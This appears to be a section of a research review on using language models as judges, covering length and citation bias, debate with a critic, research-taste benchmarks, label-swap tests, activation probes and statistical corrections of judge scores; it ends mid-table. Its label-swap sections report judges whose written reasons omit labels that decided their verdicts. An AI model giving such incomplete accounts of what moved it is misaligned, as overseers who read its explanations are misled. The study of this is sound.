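### When a correction removes real quality

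The usual correction estimates how much a judge likes length and subtracts it. Leaving out the effect of order, the statistical model is

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B))

where θ is an answer's quality, x is its length and c is the judge's taste for length. Suppose that x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and that a judge prefers long answer A to short answer B 73% of the time. The sum inside the brackets is then 1. Either A is better by 1 and the judge doesn't care about length, or the two answers are equally good and c is 1. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts.

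More comparisons don't help, as the researchers made 26 times as many and learned nothing more about c. The correction works only by assuming that length and quality are unrelated and treating anything that correlates with length as bias.

On LLMBar, which includes pairs designed to mislead judges, this assumption is often right. In one subset, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while people did so in 13%. A correction fitted to human labels raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, the judge and people chose the longer answer about equally often, and the correction made almost no difference.

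On SummEval the assumption fails, because people gave longer summaries higher scores. The paper reports this as a correlation of 0.79 but uses the symbol for a fitted coefficient, so the exact strength of the link is unclear. Removing the effect of length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries, and the share it found fell from 52% to 43% over 20 articles. On a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the share of the best answers it found fell from 58% to 52%.

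A better approach is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. If the extra words add nothing, the versions are equal in quality, and any consistent preference must come from length. This condition is easier to meet in an experiment than with real answers. Comparing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer isolates the effect of authorship in the same way.

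### Citations and strict instructions

Developers often try a simpler remedy, telling the judge to ignore presentation. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested what else this instruction does to the verdicts. They began with pairs of answers that had the same content, except that one displayed signs of evidence such as source titles or citation markers, so the right verdict was a tie. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half of the time. Source labels had a strong effect, and added length did not explain the preference.

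The researchers then wrote increasingly strict prompts, which removed the preference for citations. The judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, but the prompts made them worse at judging pairs with a smaller difference in quality. In 100 such pairs, both answers were correct, but the plain one gave all the supporting evidence and the cited one left out or weakened a step. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs.

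A prompt that told judges to put correctness first led them to call many of these differences ties. Claude chose the better answer in 71.5% of cases and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and both called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer 2% of the time. That result is weak evidence about normal use, because the prompt required ties and Zhao and colleagues intended it as a stress test. The results from the milder prompt are more worrying, because that prompt is closer to what a developer might write.

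The instruction was also unnecessary on these pairs. The reported losses imply that, with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the better answer every time, even though it had no citations. Their bias toward citations decided the verdict when the answers were equal or nearly equal, but not when the cited answer was missing a piece of evidence.

Judges did better when the work was split into two steps. A model first rewrote each answer as a plain record that left out the citations but noted whether the supporting evidence was complete. The judge then compared the two records. The three commercial judges chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of cases, at more than five times the cost of a single call. Some of that success came from the first step, which had already recorded the missing evidence.

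## Can a judge grade answers it could not produce itself?

A judge can sometimes grade an answer it could not have written, if the answer contains something it can check. On questions with a known correct answer, judges improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. Judging is harder when the judge has no test to apply. In an August 2026 study, the best model agreed with experts about safety research proposals 60% of the time (random guessing would give 50%).

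### When checking is easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, so someone who couldn't have found the factors can still confirm them. Likewise, a judge can run test cases on a program it couldn't have written. A proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones even if it couldn't have found the proof.

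This advantage depends on what the judge receives. If an answer is a number with no working and there is no test to run, the judge has to solve much of the problem to know whether the number is right. It is also often easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. One failed test is enough to reject a program, but a program that passes 20 tests may still fail on an untested input.

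Judges grade many texts that have no test, such as research proposals. A proposal can look sound and still produce nothing useful, and nobody finds out until someone does the work. To judge it in advance, a model needs much of the knowledge it would need to write a good one.

### Questions with a correct answer

JudgeBench covers tasks whose answers can be checked. One answer in each pair is objectively correct, so a judge that guesses will be right half of the time. The table shows how often six of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested chose the correct answer, and each judge's raw agreement with human votes on MT-Bench.

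| Judge | Released | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 69.6% | 78.8% |

If a judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the correct answer, GPT-4o's score means that it recognised the correct answer in about a third of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6's score means that it did so in about 91%. The same two judges are only 1.6 points apart on MT-Bench, so a developer who looked only at agreement with human preferences would have missed nearly all of this improvement. Recent models aren't all good judges, though, since GPT-5.4-mini did little better than GPT-4o.

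A high score on JudgeBench doesn't show that a judge can grade answers it could not produce itself, because a model that can solve the question can compare both answers with its own solution. Newer models can solve many more of these questions than older ones.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this connection on 1,200 model responses that people had marked correct or incorrect. Judges graded much less accurately on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped, because the judge could compare two answers instead of solving the problem. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely when given good reference answers than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model.

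An average can therefore hide poor grading on the hardest questions, which are often the ones a developer most wants graded. When a judge is no better than the model it is judging, this also limits how many human labels it can save.

### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

A judge that can't work out the answer to a question may rely on the explanation given with the answer it is grading. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using questions about images such as medical scans and charts. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. Fourteen judges graded the answers with access to the image and the question, but no reference answer. They then graded the same answers again with explanations that GPT-5.4 mini had written to support them.

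Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when the answers came with a plain justification and 28.6% when they came with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments, which used 41 different techniques, had about the same effect as a plain justification, with 29.9% rejected.

The judges also rejected fewer of the correct answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without one. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to accept, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which measures the two separately:

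d′ = z(w) − z(r)

c = ½ [z(w) + z(r)]

Here w is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and r is the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A higher d′ means the judge separates right answers from wrong ones better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. For the average rates above, a plain justification raised d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowered c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became more lenient but could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

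This change hardly shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points on average because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. But a judge used to catch errors would still miss more of them.

The content of the explanation mattered. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the added text was generic and gave no support for the answer. Explanations taken from other questions made all 14 judges more likely to reject an answer.

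The effect was much larger for the eight open models, at about 20 points, than for most of the commercial ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Gemini rejected 61.5% without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain justification. But Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the question first, reduced the effect only somewhat and inconsistently.

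GPT-5.4 mini was the worst of the 14 judges at catching the wrong answers, rejecting only 17.7% of them without an explanation. It had written those answers itself, so it may have repeated the mistakes that produced them, although self-preference could also have contributed. The study used only images, where a judge can misread a chart or scan, so the effect could differ in size for purely written answers.

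### A critic for a weaker judge

An explanation from the model that wrote the answer gives a judge only one side. In debate, a second model can argue against the answer, which may help the judge find an error it would have missed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using judges that were worse than the debaters at solving the problems.

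One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and argued for that position. After two rounds of arguments, the weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

Of the problems, 976 came from programming competitions and 120 from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Tests or hidden solutions showed which answers were right. The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. Macro-F1 averages the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly.

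| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
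| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but it judged solutions much better when a critic had examined them. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which a program failed, and the judge could check that without solving the whole problem.

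Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge is when it sees the solution alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often when it was given a critic's argument. Because the study covers only five pairings and both conditions failed together, it can't show which one matters more. The gap in solving ability does not explain where debate helped, since it was larger between Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, where debate had no effect, than between the two larger Qwen models, where debate helped a lot.

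Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later rounds made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore ask for a single independent critique, which costs less than a full debate.

Consultancy is fairly easy to beat, because the proposer's defence made judges agree with the proposer more often whether the proposer was right or wrong, as the explanations did in Cai and colleagues' study. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the judge could not see a passage that the debaters had read, but helped less when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues showed their judges the whole problem, so their gains can't come from hidden information. But they tested only problems where claims can be verified, and whether a critic helps with questions of taste or expert judgment is still unknown.

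### Research proposals with no answer key

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

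Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

To get clearer labels, Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

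Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the label on 60% of pairs. The others scored between about 41% and the upper fifties, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would score 77%. They took each proposal's score from a researcher who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, then checked how often the higher-scoring proposal matched the label. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the scores agreed with the label 83% of the time.

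People had an advantage in this comparison because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of the researchers confirmed that people agreed more often than chance only when they had discussed the proposals and were strongly confident. The researcher accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The exchange also raised the possibility that models would improve if they could debate the proposals, but the study did not test this.

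Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the instructions told them not to do. They often did this when both proposals came from the same prompt. There were 18 such pairs, and removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on them by 17 points, or about three pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs.

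### How much 92 pairs can show

For a score p on n independent pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 60% on 92 pairs, the standard error is 5.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs share proposals. Misjudging one proposal could cause a model to get ten pairs wrong and lose 11 points.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if 19 models each guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would be about 60% on average. Fable 5's result is probably not pure luck, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent confirmation.

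If the two scores are treated as independent, the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and people has a 95% interval of about 4 to 30 points, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size.

Models with strong general ability did not always score well. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. On a test of this size, guessing would usually produce a score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models are weak evidence of which is the better judge.

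A larger test, *SoundnessBench* (2026), used 1,099 research proposals with labels based on reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. On a subset that experts also judged directly, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it identified 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose from 53% to 65%, so the harsher prompt made the judge more accurate on average as well as stricter, but it still misjudged many proposals of both kinds. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and stronger models may do better.

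Agreement with experts also doesn't show whether a model chooses research that succeeds. *TasteVal* (2026) scored research taste against experimental results, and the best model beat the human experts. The low scores on TASTE are good evidence that models don't reliably predict what its ten researchers would prefer, but much weaker evidence that the models would choose worse research.

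## Do the score and the stated reasons report what moved the judge?

A judge's score and stated reasons often don't show what moved it. When researchers attach an irrelevant label to an answer, such as the year it was written, judges may change their verdicts without mentioning the label. The score can also leave out information present in the model's internal states. In one study of two open models, a simple statistical model applied to the judges' internal states usually matched experts' ratings better than the judges' scores did, although much of the largest gain came from learning how the experts used the scale.

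A judge's score and written reasons may not match its internal state or each other. For example, a label dating an answer to 1950 could lower its score, while the judge writes that the answer is unclear and doesn't mention the label. A judge could also give a good summary and a poor one the same score of 3 even though its internal state differs between them, so the score loses that information. Developers who check a judge's verdicts by reading its explanations could therefore miss what affected the score.

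### Swapping a label

In a label-swap test, a judge compares two answers, each labeled with a short statement about its origin, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)". The researchers then swap the labels without changing the answers, and measure how far the verdicts shift and how many of the written reasons mention the label.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but the figures they report are differences between two rates:

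shift = P(first answer wins when labelled new) − P(first answer wins when labelled old)

GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, and in 42 when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out, anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have changed.

GPT-4o shifted 16 points towards new stories, while Gemini shifted 16 points on explanations and 4 on stories. Both judges also preferred stories labelled as human-written over those labelled as written by a language model, by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. Neither judge mentioned a label in its reasons in any condition.

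Stated reasons can't list every influence, but these left out one that decided some of the verdicts. When swapping the labels reverses a verdict, at least one of the two verdicts must differ from the one the judge would have given without labels. Apart from random variation, a shift of 30 points therefore means the labels decided at least 30 of the 200 verdicts, so complete reasons would have mentioned the label at least 15% of the time.

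The date may be relevant to explanations, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date and the prompt asked about correctness. That might justify part of the shift on explanations, but it doesn't apply to stories, and it doesn't justify the judges' failure to mention the date. A more serious limit is that the prompt asked for the verdict first and then a brief explanation of why the chosen answer was better. The reasons could not have influenced the verdict, and the prompt didn't ask the judges what had influenced it. Judges that write their reasons first, as some do to reduce order effects, might mention labels more often.

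### Reasons that mention a label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The GPT-4o figures for the "old" and "new" labels are identical to those from 2025, so they don't count as a second confirmation. The table shows some of the results. The fifth column gives half of the shift, which is the smallest share of verdicts that the labels could have decided.

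| Judge | Labels | Material | Shift, points | Verdicts decided by label, at least | Reasons mentioning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | New, old | Stories | 71 | 35.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New, old | Stories | 31 | 15.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New, old | Explanations | 37 | 18.5% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | New, old | Explanations | 32 | 16% | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated, uneducated | Stories | 74 | 37% | 13% |
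| Qwen3-235B | Black, White | Explanations | −3 | 1.5% | 46% |

The date appeared in nearly half of Gemma's reasons on explanations and in none of its reasons on stories, although the label moved its verdicts by a similar amount on both. A developer who had checked only the reasons on explanations would have wrongly expected the reasons on stories to reveal the same influence. Across all judges and labels, verdicts shifted more on stories than on explanations (an average of 23 points against 18), but fewer of the reasons on stories mentioned the label (2% against 10%).

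The last row shows the opposite problem. The writer's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen's reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed how often the first answer won. Changes in both directions could have cancelled out, but the result gives little reason to think a label affects the verdict just because it appears in the stated reason.

All of these judges are old by current standards. Some newer evidence comes from GPT-5.5, which Zhao and colleagues tested on answers with and without displayed citations. When the cited answer won, the judge's reasons usually did mention the cue, by describing the answer as better supported or easier to verify. But the reasons could also mention the citations when GPT-5.5 rated the answers equal. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate noticing a cue from using it, and treat the written reasons only as supporting evidence.

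### When the verdict stays the same

Labels might change a judge's reasons even when they don't change its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 summary comparisons. In the main experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92.

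The study treats each label as an intervention. If r is the ranking, X the texts and C the labels, a judge that ignores labels should satisfy

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

and the measurable properties of its explanations should not depend on C either. Tapwal and colleagues compared verdicts without labels to verdicts with four kinds of labelling. One called summary 1 a language model's work and summary 2 a traditional program's, and another reversed this. A third used a badge with no useful information, and the last revealed the original labels after the judge had seen the reversed ones.

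Labels had a large effect on verdicts. When Mistral-7B assessed the summaries on four criteria before deciding, it called 710 of the 1,000 pairs ties without labels. With labels, it called only 76 ties and chose summary 1 in 920 pairs. It still chose summary 1 in 898 pairs when the labels were reversed, so it wasn't simply favouring text labelled as a language model's. The study doesn't establish why labels in either order led it to choose summary 1 instead of calling ties. When the two texts were identical, all five judges called at least 97.6% of pairs ties despite the labels.

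The evidence on explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues represent each explanation as a vector and define the distance between two of them as (1 − cos)/2, where cos measures how closely the vectors point the same way. They report average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations of the same verdict with and without labels, which implies an average cosine of −0.5 or lower. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to be that opposed, so the reported figures may measure something else, such as the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

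A second measure tests whether an explanation's wording is closer to the description of the label it favours. With the verdict unchanged, this score was about 0.43 for Mistral and 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, but at most about 0.10 for the other three judges. No human readers checked it.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the judge first takes notes quoting evidence for each criterion, can't revise them, and then scores from them alone. Mistral judged about 82% of pairs to be ties, with or without labels. A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, but the study had no human verdicts on pairs with a clear winner, so we don't know whether the method would find the better summary when there is one.

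### Reading a judge's internal state

Researchers can also study the model's internal computations instead of its stated reasons. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries in the longer list, called features, are easier to link to single properties of a text. One well-known feature, for example, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A *probe* is a simple statistical model trained to predict something from activations or features. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the activations contain information about what it predicts.

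Haldar, Cho and colleagues used both tools in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, scored SummEval's 1,600 summaries on the four criteria. Each score was G-Eval's probability-weighted average, rounded to a whole number. The researchers recorded activations from a layer near the output at the end of the prompt, just before the judge would give its score.

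They then looked for features that were active unusually often on summaries the experts had rated highly, or on those they had rated poorly, and found between 42 and 87 for each judge and criterion. They trained the probes to predict the experts' median rating from these features on 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. The table gives agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha.

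| Criterion | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better than the score in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Gemma on consistency, where the score did better. The gain on fluency was by far the largest, while both gains on relevance were small enough to be due to chance. Haldar and colleagues conclude that studies of a judge's output alone understate what the judge represents.

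### Did the judges have information that their scores left out?

The probes had an advantage because they learned from expert ratings, while the judges saw none. On fluency, the experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts' score on only 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%, mostly because the judges were stricter, and alpha counts that strictness as disagreement. Before rounding, both judges' scores ranked the summaries in roughly the right direction (Kendall's τ was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen), so the negative alphas don't mean that the judges preferred badly written sentences.

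To test how much of the gain came from training, Haldar and colleagues trained a similar model on only the probabilities that each judge gave to the scores 1 to 5. This raised alpha on fluency to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, so about four-fifths of Gemma's gain and seven-tenths of Qwen's required no access to the internal state. The probes on internal features still reached a higher alpha, by 0.18 for Gemma and 0.21 for Qwen.

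The coherence results are better evidence of missing information, even though the gain looks smaller. Training on Gemma's output probabilities raised alpha only from 0.50 to 0.51, while the probe reached 0.68. The same training lowered alpha for Qwen. Learning the experts' scale therefore can't account for the probe's gains.

The fluency rubric causes a different problem because it required judges to penalise formatting problems and check capitalisation, but SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. One begins "paul merson was brought on" and puts a space before each full stop. A judge that followed the rubric strictly would have been right to deduct points from nearly every summary, while the experts evidently overlooked the lower case. Low fluency scores would then reflect the instructions rather than the judge's failure to report its own assessment. Repeating the test with normal capitals,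 or telling the judge to ignore case, would show how much of the gap remains.

The probes may also have recognised which system wrote a summary. A probe that recognised GPT-2's style, for example, could predict GPT-2's usual rating without judging the summary. Haldar and colleagues split the summaries at random, so the same articles and 16 systems appeared in both the training and test data. Differences between articles explained almost none of the variation in expert ratings, but differences between systems explained up to 31% on one criterion. Predictions based only on the system could therefore have a correlation of up to about 0.56 (√0.31) with the ratings.

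Haldar and colleagues offer two replies. First, a probe based on 13 surface properties, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached an alpha of at most 0.14, so simple stylistic traces weren't enough to explain the results. Second, they argue that recognising systems would help about equally on all four criteria, whereas features selected for one criterion predicted it better than the combined set did. The second argument is weak because a system can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Among the 12 abstractive systems, for example, GPT-2 ranked fourth for coherence but second from last for consistency. Activations may also identify a system in ways that the 13 properties miss. Testing the probes on systems left out of training would show whether they depend on recognising systems, and could shrink the gains on every criterion.

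The study shows that the judge's activations contain information useful for predicting expert ratings. But the probe may have been what combined that information, so the study doesn't show that the judge had formed an assessment it didn't report.

### When a probe helps

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a larger study, found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, the verdicts of 50 open judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time, averaged over both answer orders, while probes on the judges' activations reached 84.6%. However, always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the influence of length, position and other surface properties was removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

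On JudgeBench, the best probes scored 54.8% and the order-averaged verdicts scored 54.5%. When these judges chose a wrong answer on that benchmark, the probes found almost no sign of the right one in the models' internal states.

Probes also gave no advantage on two tasks in Indian languages where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Haldar and colleagues' judges also scored texts one at a time, so the gains from probes in that study may not carry over to other material. But the two Indian-language tasks had only 80 human-scored items each, which is very little for training and testing a probe.

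### Changing the score from inside

Predicting a rating from activations doesn't show that those activations affect the score. To test that, researchers have to change them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added irrelevant cues to answers, such as the prefix "GPT-2:" or a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful. In three open models, they calculated the typical difference v between the activations with and without a cue, then added a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer:

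h′ = h + αv

A positive α gave an answer without the cue a score similar to that of an answer with it, and a negative α returned an answer with the cue to roughly its original score. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a probe provides, though the cue could also affect the score in other ways.

The requested output format can also affect the score. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) locates a compact group of components in the middle and later layers that carries out much of the evaluation. Reliability also depends on how the model converts this evaluation into the word or number it outputs, so the same internal assessment can lead to different scores in different formats.

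Removing a bias from a model's activations doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the activations that carried length bias. Removing it eliminated the judges' preference for longer answers but did not improve their agreement with people. Recovering the useful information still required a probe and human labels, and developers can do this only with models whose activations they can access.

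## How far can human labels and panels of judges correct the scores?

A sample of human labels can remove a judge's average error from a pass rate or a win rate, but when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Different models make many of the same mistakes, so adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In one test, nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

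### Working back from the pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's answers. A human-labelled sample shows that it accepts 90% of good answers, which is its sensitivity, and rejects 60% of bad ones, which is its specificity. It therefore also passes 40% of the bad answers. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

0.70 = 0.9θ + 0.4(1 − θ)

and θ is 0.60. The raw score was ten points too high. For any pass rate p, sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the same steps give

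θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

The judge in the example would pass 40% of the answers from a system that is always wrong and 90% from one that is always right. It overstates a system's accuracy when the true rate is below 80% and understates it when the true rate is above 80%. It also halves differences, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as five.

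The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. The correction divides by J, so it also magnifies any error in the estimates of p, q₀ and q₁. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human-labelled sample. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels, and a low J inflates all three. Lee and colleagues reduce the variance somewhat by labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels between good and bad answers according to where the judge errs more.

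### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average score on the rest:

θ = average judge score − average of (judge score − human label)

If people pass 120 of 200 sampled answers and the judge passes 140, the judge's average error is 0.10, and subtracting it lowers the judge's overall pass rate from 70% to 60%. The same correction works for scores on a scale. The interval around the corrected score widens when there are few labels or when the judge's error varies a lot from answer to answer. If the error is constant, a few labels are enough to correct it.

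A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

θ = human average + λ(judge's average elsewhere − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best λ approaches 0 as the judge becomes less informative, so if the judge is useless, the estimate uses only the human labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all of these methods. The table applies them to the judge in the example, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited supply of judged answers.

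| Method | 95% interval around the true 60% |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.7 points |
| PPI | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that its large-sample variance is never smaller than PPI's, and that PPI++ has the smallest possible variance for pass-or-fail labels.

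Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, using the Rogan–Gladen correction, and found that none, not even Claude Opus 4.6, would beat simply counting the human labels. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to beat that count. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. With enough labels, a different correction, PPI++, is never worse than human labels alone, so the Chatbot Arena finding reflects the choice of correction as much as the quality of the judges.

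Rogan–Gladen does have an advantage when the labels come from somewhere else. Suppose the developer reuses labels from an older system that was right only 30% of the time. The judge would have passed 55% of those answers, so PPI would subtract the 25-point difference from the new system's 70% and give 45%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 60% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations. The two groups recommend different methods largely because Chen and colleagues assume a fresh random sample of the answers being evaluated, while Lee and colleagues want to reuse old labels.

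### Precision and cost in practice

Both groups checked coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals built from raw judge scores almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals had coverage close to 95%. On real Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, with people labelling a tenth of the comparisons, coverage was 95% to 99%.

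Chen and colleagues used newer votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels. The table shows results for 90% intervals over 1,000 random choices of which votes to use as labels.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
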